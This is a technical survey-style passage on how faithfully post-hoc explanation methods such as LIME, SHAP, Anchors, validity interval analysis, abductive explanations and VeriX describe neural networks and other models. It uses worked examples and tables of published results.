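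Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of present and absent components, and $D$ is a distance. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original.

LIME's loss compares predicted probabilities instead of class labels, so it distinguishes 0.51 from 0.99, which the usual fidelity percentage of the 1990s did not. It is also computed on generated inputs, whereas Craven used real held-out cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating each explanation's faithfulness on LIME's samples and showing users the result, but left this for later work. Such an estimate would have the same weakness as Towell and Shavlik's figures, because it would test the surrogate on the samples used to fit it.

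### How wide is a neighbourhood?

Craven's five-input unit fires when $x_1$ is true and at least two of "$x_2$ is true", "$x_3$ is true" and "$x_5$ is false" hold. Consider an input that satisfies all four conditions, and let the squared distance be the number of inputs changed. Each change then multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. A linear model fitted to all 32 inputs with these weights has the following coefficients:

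| Weight factor per changed input | Coefficient of "$x_1$ is true" | Coefficient of each other condition | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no locality) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 1/9 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The last column gives $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the unit's output that the linear model reproduces. It is highest in the narrowest neighbourhood, where the explanation almost omits three of the four conditions. The omission is correct at that scale, because changing any one of those three leaves the unit on, while changing $x_1$ alone switches it off. But a reader would learn very little about the unit from this explanation, even though its $R^2$ is 0.97.

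High local fidelity can therefore come from describing a smaller region, and a fidelity figure needs the width of the neighbourhood beside it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) argues that choosing the right neighbourhood is not trivial. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) drops the assumption that a right one exists. It proposes an interactive approach in which locality can vary, and treats high coverage as a merit in a local surrogate because it shows how far the explanation generalizes. Another repair, OptiLIME, picks the width automatically to balance fidelity against stability, according to the survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

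### Recovering features that a readable model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two kinds of readable classifier, logistic regression and decision trees, trained to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each prediction used. They then measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in the explanation. LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure that removed one word at a time had much lower recall on the trees, because removing a single word often left the output unchanged, as with $x_2$ in Craven's unit.

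This test addresses Rudin's objection that a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. However, recall doesn't penalize extra words. If a prediction depends on three words, a list of ten that includes them scores 100%, whatever the other seven are. Recall also doesn't check the size or direction of the weights. And the test only works for models that people can already read. One of the models tested was linear, which is the easiest case for a linear surrogate.

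Another experiment covered models that are harder to read, including random forests of 1,000 trees. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed the black box's prediction. They then checked whether LIME's linear model predicted the same change. LIME outperformed all three alternatives on every classifier. This experiment is closer to a direct test of local fidelity, and it resembles the deletion tests that researchers now use for attributions.

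### SHAP is exact at one input

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus a score for each feature present. They wanted the scores to satisfy a condition they called local accuracy:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the model's output when no feature is known, which in SHAP is the model's average output. Despite its name, the condition is a kind of fidelity, because it compares the explanation with the model rather than with the truth.

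SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $M$ the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes.

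For Craven's unit with evenly spread inputs, the average output is 0.25. For the same input as before, revealing $x_1$ before any of the other three relevant inputs raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5. Revealing it after one of them raises the expected output from 0.375 to 0.75, and after two or three of them from 0.5 to 1. Since $x_1$ is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth among the four, its score is $(0.25 + 0.375 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4$, or about 0.41. Each of the other three scores about 0.11, and $x_4$ scores 0. The average and the scores add up to 1, the unit's output for this input.

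That sum is exact for this input but doesn't give the output for similar inputs. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ both become false, the unit stops firing, but subtracting their scores from 1 leaves 0.77. That figure is close to the unit's 75% firing rate when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are unknown. SHAP scores describe the effect of learning a feature's value, and reading them as the effect of changing it can be badly misleading.

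Local accuracy is also easy to satisfy. Giving the irrelevant $x_4$ a score of 0.75 and every other feature 0 would produce the same sum. Lundberg and Lee exclude such explanations by adding two conditions, missingness and consistency, and prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this uniqueness result.

They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and uses the weights

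$$\pi_{x'}(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when every feature is present or none is, which forces the explanation to be exact in those two cases. In between, the weights are symmetric. With five features, a copy that retains only one counts as much as a copy that lacks only one. This version, Kernel SHAP, is local in the sense that it explains one output, but it doesn't concentrate on inputs close to the original as LIME does.

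### Anchors: precision and coverage

A linear explanation also doesn't show where it stops applying. If LIME shows that "not" made the model's prediction more positive for a sentence containing "not bad", a reader might expect the same effect in "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) returned to if-then rules in *Anchors* to address this. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input, that nearly guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. For "not bad", the anchor is the presence of both words.

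Let $D$ be a distribution of altered inputs, and let $A(z) = 1$ mean that the rule $A$ applies to $z$. Then

$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\right], \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\left[A(z) = 1\right]$$

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) originally defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how accurate those predictions are.

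For an input on which Craven's unit fires, possible rules include:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 50% | 50% |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 75% | 25% |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$ | 100% | 12.5% |

Each extra condition halves the coverage. If the required precision is 95%, only the last rule qualifies, and it is one of the three rules that Craven wrote for this unit. The rule misses half the inputs on which the unit fires, so it is incomplete as a description of the unit, but an anchor doesn't have to account for inputs it doesn't cover. An input on which $x_1$ is false has a much simpler anchor, since "$x_1$ is false" alone has 100% precision and 50% coverage.

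Trepan had already used the same two quantities under other names. The path to a leaf is a rule, the leaf's reach is the rule's coverage, and the leaf's fidelity is the rule's precision. *Anchors* cites Trepan only as a global imitation that may mislead people because it isn't clear where the imitation is faithful. Trepan's leaf estimates could have helped show where it is, but Craven and Shavlik used them to decide where to grow the tree, not to tell readers which parts to rely on.

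The search for an anchor starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. The algorithm keeps ten candidates at each stage and uses most of its queries on those hardest to tell apart. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

### The guarantee and Trepan's stopping rule

Nobody can run a large model on every possible input, so the algorithm estimates precision from samples. It accepts a rule when

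$$\Pr\left[\text{precision}(A) \geq \tau\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

with $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$ in the published experiments. Trepan stops splitting a leaf when, with 95% confidence, the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. The two guarantees have the same form and the same numbers, 22 years apart.

Trepan uses its test only to decide when to stop splitting. When the tree reaches its size limit, it keeps the remaining leaves, however mixed the network's answers are in them. Every anchor, however, has to pass its test. If no short rule passes, the algorithm keeps adding conditions, and in the worst case the rule restates the whole input, which is valid but useless. In one example, the model gave a person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, which is close to the decision boundary, and the anchor needed nine conditions.

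The calculations also differ slightly. Under Trepan's formula, 52 identical answers are enough. If the network gives a different answer to 5% of a leaf's inputs, the chance that 52 samples include none of those inputs is $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. It would take 59 samples to bring this below 5%. The *Anchors* algorithm has no fixed sample size and samples until its lower bound on precision rises above 95% or its upper bound falls below 95%.

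Both methods allow exceptions, unlike formal methods, which prove that a rule holds for every input. Their guarantees also apply only to the distribution that generated the samples. An anchor with 95% precision on altered inputs could have much lower precision on real ones.

### Applying anchors to new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues checked this on three tabular datasets, with models that predicted income (adult), rearrest (rcdv) and bad loans (lending). They generated an explanation for each case in a validation set, then applied it to real test cases. For LIME, they simulated one user who applies each linear explanation to every case and another who applies it only when it gives a confident answer, with the cutoff tuned to match the anchors' precision.

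| Data | Model | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to every case | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at matched precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rcdv | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rcdv | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
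| Rcdv | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors stayed precise on real cases, with only two averages slightly below 95%. Their coverage was less impressive. Anchors for the rearrest network applied, on average, to about one person in 90. At matched precision, LIME covered more cases than the anchors in five of the nine comparisons, so its linear models contained useful information about cases other than the one being explained. But the cutoffs needed to match the anchors' precision ranged from 67% to 91% and came from the test set, so a real user couldn't have found them.

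Anchors can also be combined to cover more cases. On the rearrest data, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half the cases, while a single anchor for the boosted trees covered 4.8% on average.

The researchers then asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, with "I don't know" as an option. After seeing one anchor for the income model, students made a prediction on 43% of cases and were always right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made a prediction on 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. Multiplying these figures suggests that the LIME users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% incorrectly, compared with 43% and none for the anchor users. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does.

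On the rearrest data, a single LIME explanation did better by either standard. Precision was about 98% with both methods, but LIME users answered 55% of cases and anchor users 25%. After a second explanation, precision fell to 73% for LIME users and stayed at 96% for anchor users. Only about half of the 26 students saw each combination of data and method, so each figure is rough. Users were also faster with anchors in every comparison. For the income model, they took 13 seconds per prediction after the first anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after the first LIME explanation.

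### Altered inputs unlike real ones

Trepan lost fidelity on telephone faults when it drew dependent features independently, and methods that explain single predictions can have the same problem. The rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" has a precision of 75% on Craven's unit if the inputs are independent. In real cases, its precision is 100% if $x_3$ always equals $x_2$, and 50% if $x_3$ is always the opposite of $x_2$. For pictures, *Anchors* superimposes part of the image on another, which produced beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies. The model still classified these as beagles, but its answers may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary photographs.

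SHAP's definition accounts for dependence between features, since $v(S)$ is an average over the unknown features given the known ones. In practice, Lundberg and Lee simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that this assumption may give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to dependent features and approximate the true Shapley values more accurately in several examples.

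This repair can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Independent sampling gives $x_1$ all the credit. If the dependence is included, each feature gets half, because learning $x_2$ is as informative as learning $x_1$. Someone investigating whether a program uses race would want the answer from independent sampling, even though it relies on combinations of features that never occur.

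Burger measured how often altered inputs are impossible by adding random noise to five features of census records, including capital gains and losses, which cannot be negative. About 73% of the altered records broke a physical constraint. Most people have no capital gain or loss, and noise around zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two features is negative in three quarters of such records. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference, but resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations.

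LIME's own generator did better on a different set of six features, with only 0.2% of its records breaking a constraint. However, a detector of unusual records flagged 36% of the generated records, compared with 10% of real ones. Burger tested surrogates fitted to the generated records on nearby real records. Their mean squared disagreement with the model was 0.017, compared with 0.006 for surrogates fitted to resampled real records. He cautions that the two kinds of sample differ in several ways, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

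Many LIME variants are designed to generate more realistic samples. Knab and colleagues describe ALIME, which uses a neural network trained to reconstruct the data, and GMM-LIME, which samples from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Bastani and colleagues had used the same kind of mixture to extract global trees.

### How papers report local fidelity now

Recent papers define fidelity much as LIME did. *ABLE* (2025) requires the surrogate to capture the model's behaviour in the "immediate vicinity" of the input. The measures of fidelity vary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports $R^2$ on generated neighbours, and *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages that score over all test cases. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports the root-mean-square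 error over 50,000 samples generated within a fixed radius.

With $\bar{f}$ for the black box's average output on the neighbours,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(f(z) - \bar{f}\bigr)^2}$$

$R^2$ works like Burger's skill score with a constant guess as the reference, so it has a built-in baseline. But $R^2$ and the root-mean-square error can rank explanations in opposite orders. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 0.1, $R^2$ is 0.89. Where the model is nearly flat, with a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.008 gives an $R^2$ of only 0.36. The second surrogate is far closer to the model but explains a smaller share of the variation. Reporting both measures would avoid the ambiguity.

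An average over the neighbourhood can also hide poor fidelity near the input. Burger fitted surrogates around 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary, apparently without weighting samples by distance as LIME does. Mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 near the point. Only 4.3% of the samples were that close, so they hardly affected the average. The surrogates' skill relative to a constant guess was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the point.

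Results are hard to compare across papers. Knab and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate LIME variants, and no public code for half the methods they reviewed. Researchers often compare a new variant only with the original LIME, and choose measures that confirm the improvement they set out to make. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* raises a similar concern about attributions, where users have many metrics but are still unsure how to choose a method.

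### Repeated runs, rival methods and the 1995 criterion

Because LIME samples at random, running it again on the same input can change the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. In the energy study, repeated explanations were very consistent for fault detection but varied more for a neural network's energy predictions near the boundary between building types.

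Burger found that redrawing a sample of real records changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling features, which breaks the connections between them, changed it in 16% to 20%. Yet the surrogates' disagreement with the model on real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Different lists of important features can be about equally faithful by that measure, so fidelity alone isn't enough to choose between them.

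Variants of LIME that address its instability include S-LIME, which estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, and DLIME, which takes its samples from clusters of training data. Knab and colleagues' survey lists 48 techniques, 20 of which address stability. A stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, a method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be stable, but the order would not reflect how the model made its prediction.

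Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often run into such conflicts. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. They didn't compare the scores themselves, which mean different things in different methods. The researchers based six measures on these concerns, including feature agreement (the share of top features that two explanations have in common) and rank agreement (the share that also have the same position).

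One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 over image patches. But the pixel rankings of two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001.

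Like fidelity, these measures need baselines. On data about criminal defendants, the researchers compared the top five of seven features and treated feature agreement below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement. Any two lists of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. Rank agreement is more informative here because two random lists would average only 0.14.

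Practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the disagreements. Of the 14 who had encountered them in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and about a third had no clear approach. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations, 32% of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky when the model behaves strangely. For the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Someone who trusted intuition might have preferred an explanation that highlighted the animal. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 of 27 students mentioned the snow, up from 12 before.

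*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by letting developers control during training how much explanations disagree. This has the same drawback as training networks to have rule-like units, since the explanation then describes a different model. More agreement also doesn't guarantee more fidelity, because methods can produce the same wrong explanation.

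The consistency criterion of Andrews and colleagues required rules from different training sessions to classify test examples the same way, so it compared outputs rather than lists of features. Burger's surrogates would probably do well on such a test. With LIME's own generator excluded, each set of surrogates had a typical error of about 0.08 relative to the model, so any two sets could differ by at most about 0.16. Their top features could still differ in up to a fifth of cases.

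The word "consistency" has also changed meaning. Knab and colleagues use it to mean that a method gives the same explanation when an input stays the same or changes only slightly. For Lundberg and Lee, it means that if a feature's contribution is at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be too. Neither definition involves retraining the model on the same data, as the 1995 criterion did. Retraining is still useful for a scientist who wants to learn about the data. If two equally accurate networks rely on different features, a perfectly stable method will give a different explanation for each, and running it repeatedly on one network won't reveal that the other exists.

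## Rules proved to hold: validity intervals and formal explanations

An anchor's precision is estimated from samples. If a rule covers a million inputs and the network gives a different output on ten of them, a few thousand samples will probably include none of the ten. Some researchers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted to know whether a rule holds on every input it covers. A rule proved to do so has a precision of exactly 100%, whatever distribution the inputs come from. Its precision doesn't have to be measured on a test set, so the remaining questions are how many inputs the rules cover and how long the rules are.

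### Three early ways to check a rule

Craven describes how three methods decide whether to accept a candidate rule. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method tests the rule on two inputs. The first has a 1 for every feature the rule requires to be true and a 0 for every other feature. The second also has a 1 for every feature the rule requires to be false. The method accepts the rule if the network predicts the rule's class for the first input but not for the second.

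On Craven's five-input unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold term of −9, the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" passes the check. The first test input gives $6 + 4 - 9 = 1$, so the unit fires, and the second gives −3, so it doesn't. The rule is true, but the check tested only one of the four inputs the rule covers. If the weight of $x_4$ were −4 instead of 0, the check would give the same result, because $x_4$ is 0 in both test inputs, but the rule would be false, since the total with $x_4$ true and $x_3$ false is $6 + 4 - 4 - 9 = -3$. A correct rule would also need the condition "not $x_4$". Saito and Nakano capped the number of such conditions to keep the search short, and Craven points out that this can make the method accept rules that are too general.

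Gallant's method, published in 1993, uses intervals instead of single inputs. It gives the features in the rule their required values and lets every other feature range from 0 to 1. It then calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could have, layer by layer, up to the output. For the original five-input unit, the fixed values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and "not $x_5$" contribute 1, and $x_3$ can add up to 4, so the total lies between 1 and 5. The total is therefore always positive, which proves the rule. Without "not $x_5$", the total lies between −3 and 5, so the method cannot prove the shorter rule, which is in fact false.

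This calculation is exact for a single unit, but in a network with hidden units it can miss true rules because it treats the hidden activations as independent. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that receive $10x - 5$ and $5 - 10x$. With the logistic activation function, the two activations always add up to 1, so an output unit that fires when their sum exceeds 0.5 will always fire. But each activation can range from about 0.007 to 0.993, so Gallant's method puts the sum between about 0.01 and 1.99 and can't prove that the output unit always fires.

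Gallant's method can therefore reject a true rule but, unlike Saito and Nakano's, never accepts a false one.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's validity interval analysis, presented at a conference in 1994 and published in 1995, can prove the rule in the last example. It too gives each unit an interval of possible activations, but it works by contradiction. To test whether the output always fires when certain conditions hold, it restricts the inputs to those that meet the conditions and the output to values at which it does not fire. It then narrows all the intervals as far as it can. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy both restrictions, and the rule is proved.

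The narrowing uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. For a layer of units $k$ that feeds a layer of units $i$, the constraints are

$$a_k \leq x_k \leq b_k, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(a_i) \leq \sum_k w_{ik}x_k + \theta_i \leq \sigma^{-1}(b_i)$$

where $[a, b]$ is a unit's interval and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. Undoing the squashing with $\sigma^{-1}$ makes the constraints linear. In the forward phase, the program finds the lowest and highest input that each unit in the later layer could receive, and narrows that unit's interval accordingly. In the backward phase, it finds the lowest and highest activation of each earlier unit that is compatible with the intervals in the later layer. The phases alternate through all the layers. Since intervals can only shrink or stay the same, the process converges.

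In the example with two hidden units, the analysis starts from the assumption that the output doesn't fire, so the two activations add up to at most 0.5. Neither can be below 0.007, so neither can be above 0.493. That requires $x$ to be below 0.5 for the first hidden unit and above 0.5 for the second. Both can't be true, so the output always fires. Gallant's method can't reach this conclusion because it only calculates forwards.

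Thrun's method still fails to prove some true rules. He explained that linear programming treats each layer of weights separately, which makes the narrowing of intervals "overly careful". Only an interval for each unit passes from one layer to the next, with no record of which activations can occur together. Suppose a network has two inputs and three hidden units, each of which switches off in a different corner of the square of possible inputs. The corners are far enough apart that at least two units are always fully on. The output fires when the three activations add up to more than 1.5, so it always fires. To prove this, the method assumes that the output doesn't fire and checks for a contradiction. But under that assumption any hidden unit could still be fully on if the other two were off, so the backward phase can't narrow any of their intervals and no contradiction appears.

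Thrun thought optimizing over several layers at once would prove more rules, but warned that efficient methods for doing so might also accept inaccurate rules.

A method for checking rules also needs candidate rules to check. Thrun could start with a rule that covered a single input and widen its conditions as long as the analysis could still prove the result. Or he could start with a rule that covered everything and split it whenever the proof failed. He also suggested training a decision tree on the same data and checking its rules against the network.

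### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the first approach on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of the arm's five joints. The rules had to separate safe configurations from those in which the arm would hit the table. The network had only 13 units and learned from 8,192 examples. Thrun generated random configurations and extracted a new rule from each one that no earlier rule covered.

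One of these rules states that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. The starting point had ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each joint, and the analysis showed that eight of them were unnecessary. This rule alone covers 17.1% of all configurations, but most rules cover far less:

| Rules | Average coverage of one rule | Combined coverage |
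|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space, but in the table the first 100 rules cover less than half. He may have meant the 11 most useful rules rather than the first 11, though he doesn't say so.

The rules overlap heavily. Ten thousand rules that cover 0.335% of the space each have a combined volume about 33 times that of the space, so a covered configuration falls under about 40 rules on average. Thrun calls the first 50% of coverage "the easy half". Later rules come from configurations near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a rule can't extend far without crossing it. No finite number of rules will cover everything, because each rule is a box with straight sides and the boundary is curved.

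The rules have perfect fidelity on the 84.4% of configurations they cover. They give no answer for the other 15.6%, which are close to the boundary, where an operator most needs one. The percentages refer to volume, with every configuration equally likely, so they don't show how much of the arm's actual work the rules would cover.

Thrun doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact. "Neural networks are their own best description," he wrote. He was more hopeful about individual rules. Approximate methods accumulate errors from layer to layer, so he thought his proofs were a promising way to extend rule extraction to deep networks.

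Later results with a similar method varied widely between networks. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003), cite Thrun and also expand single input points into boxes. For one network trained on data about liver disorders, 64 rules covered the whole input space. Ten networks trained on the same data averaged 6,357 rules and 93% coverage. None of their four problems had more than six input variables, because the computation needed to search for uncovered regions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

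### Abductive explanations

Proved rules came back as explanations of single predictions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, borrowed the idea of abduction from logic, where it means finding hypotheses that would account for an observation. Suppose a model $f$ gives the output $c$ for an input $v$. An abductive explanation is a set $A$ of features for which

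$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in A, \text{ then } f(x) = c$$

and from which no feature can be removed without making this false. In other words, the values of these features guarantee the output whatever the others are.

To find one, the algorithm starts with all the features and tries to release them one at a time. For example, one input to Craven's unit has $x_1$ to $x_4$ true and $x_5$ false. Releasing $x_1$ could lower the total to −1, so $x_1$ has to stay. The algorithm can release $x_2$, because the total can't then fall below 1. Releasing $x_3$ as well could lower the total to −3, so $x_3$ stays. The algorithm can also release $x_4$, which has no effect, but $x_5$ has to stay. This leaves "$x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$", one of the three rules Craven wrote for this unit. Working through the features in reverse order gives another, "$x_1$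 and $x_2$ and $x_3$".

This is close to what Thrun did when he started from one configuration of the arm and removed eight of its ten bounds. The main difference is in the proof. Ignatiev and colleagues studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They described every unit with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable, then gave the whole problem to a solver. Because the solver handles all the layers together, it doesn't miss true rules as Thrun's method does. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves the rule or finds an input that breaks it, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

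The first networks had only one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. For data with 9 to 32 features, the solver usually found an explanation in under a second. The explanations kept 60% of the features on average, and all of them for some inputs. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart, the solver took about 53 seconds per image, and the explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. Which pixels remained depended heavily on the order in which the algorithm removed them. When it started at the top left, the explanation consisted of the lower part of the image. Starting far from the centre produced a different set of pixels. All of these explanations are provably correct, so correctness alone gives a reader no reason to prefer one.

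Ignatiev and colleagues also looked for the smallest possible explanation. This search was much slower and never finished within an hour for the digits. On smaller data sets, the explanations it found were only slightly shorter, averaging 53% of the features.

Abductive explanations also fix each listed feature at its exact value, whereas Thrun's rules allowed a range. This makes no difference for true-or-false features, but it does for continuous ones such as joint angles. A rule that applies only when one joint is at exactly 80° and another at exactly 20° covers 0% of the arm's configurations by volume, while Thrun's rule with two upper bounds covered 17.1%.

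### Auditing Anchors and LIME

The same kind of solver can check explanations from other methods. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked explanations of boosted tree ensembles rather than neural networks. They treated each explanation as a rule and used the solver to search for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction.

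One small example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, Anchors explained the prediction "reptile" by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But the same data set contains a toad, which also has none of these, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two of the four conditions are also irrelevant, because the model never uses hair or teeth. A proved explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Together they keep the scores of the six other classes at −0.0537 or below. The score for "reptile" depends only on whether the animal is venomous and is never lower than −0.0445, so the model classifies every animal that meets the six conditions as a reptile.

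The full audit covered every distinct case in five data sets:

| Data | Anchors with an exception | LIME explanations with an exception | Average length of an anchor | Average length after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad loans (lending) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Rearrest (compas) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
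| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The last column gives the number of conditions after the solver added missing ones and removed unnecessary ones. On the loan data, where most anchors were already correct, the proved explanations were almost the same length as the anchors. On the German credit data, they were four times as long.

These failure rates look worse than they are, because the audit rejects a rule for one exception among all possible combinations of features, whereas anchors are meant to reach a precision of only about 95%. They roughly achieved that on real cases from the recidivism data, and they could do so even if nearly every anchor had an exception somewhere. LIME's top features aren't meant to guarantee the prediction, so its column measures how often they happen to do so. The audit still matters to anyone who reads an anchor as a strict rule, as a doctor or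 a judge easily might.

*Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites a formal analysis with a more damaging finding, that the accuracy estimates from Anchors were unrealistically high and its rules were therefore less precise than claimed.

A strict audit covers every possible input, including inputs that could never occur, such as a five-year-old with a doctorate, so some of the exceptions it finds may be impossible cases. An auditor could exclude them by adding background knowledge about how features are related, but the proof would then depend on that knowledge, and an error in it could make the guarantee false.

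### VeriX and small changes to an image

For images, letting the pixels outside the explanation take any value is a very severe test. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) allows each of them to change only by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The explanation is a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction under all such changes to the rest. Each pixel in the explanation also comes with a counterexample, an altered image that gets a different prediction when that pixel may change too.

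The method first tries to release the pixels to which the model is least sensitive, which makes the explanations smaller. For handwritten digits and an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, they contained 181 of 784 pixels on average, compared with 294 when the order was random. The explanations often include parts of the black background. Recognizing a 2, for example, may depend on certain pixels not being white, because otherwise the digit could be a 0 or a 3.

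Choosing $\varepsilon$ has much the same effect as choosing the neighbourhood width in LIME. For one image of a 0, no change of 1% could alter the prediction, so the explanation at that $\varepsilon$ was empty. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the explanation longer and the guarantee stronger.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors by pasting other images behind each anchor. Only 37 of 100 anchors for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs kept the original prediction through all 1,000 changes. Their 100% figure for VeriX covers only changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, which are much milder than a new background. The test is also stricter than the guarantee Anchors provides. A rule with a precision of exactly 95% has a 60% chance of keeping the prediction through 10 random changes and a 0.6% chance through 100. In the experiment, 85% of the anchors for digits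 kept it through 10 changes and 52% through 100, so many were probably more precise than required.

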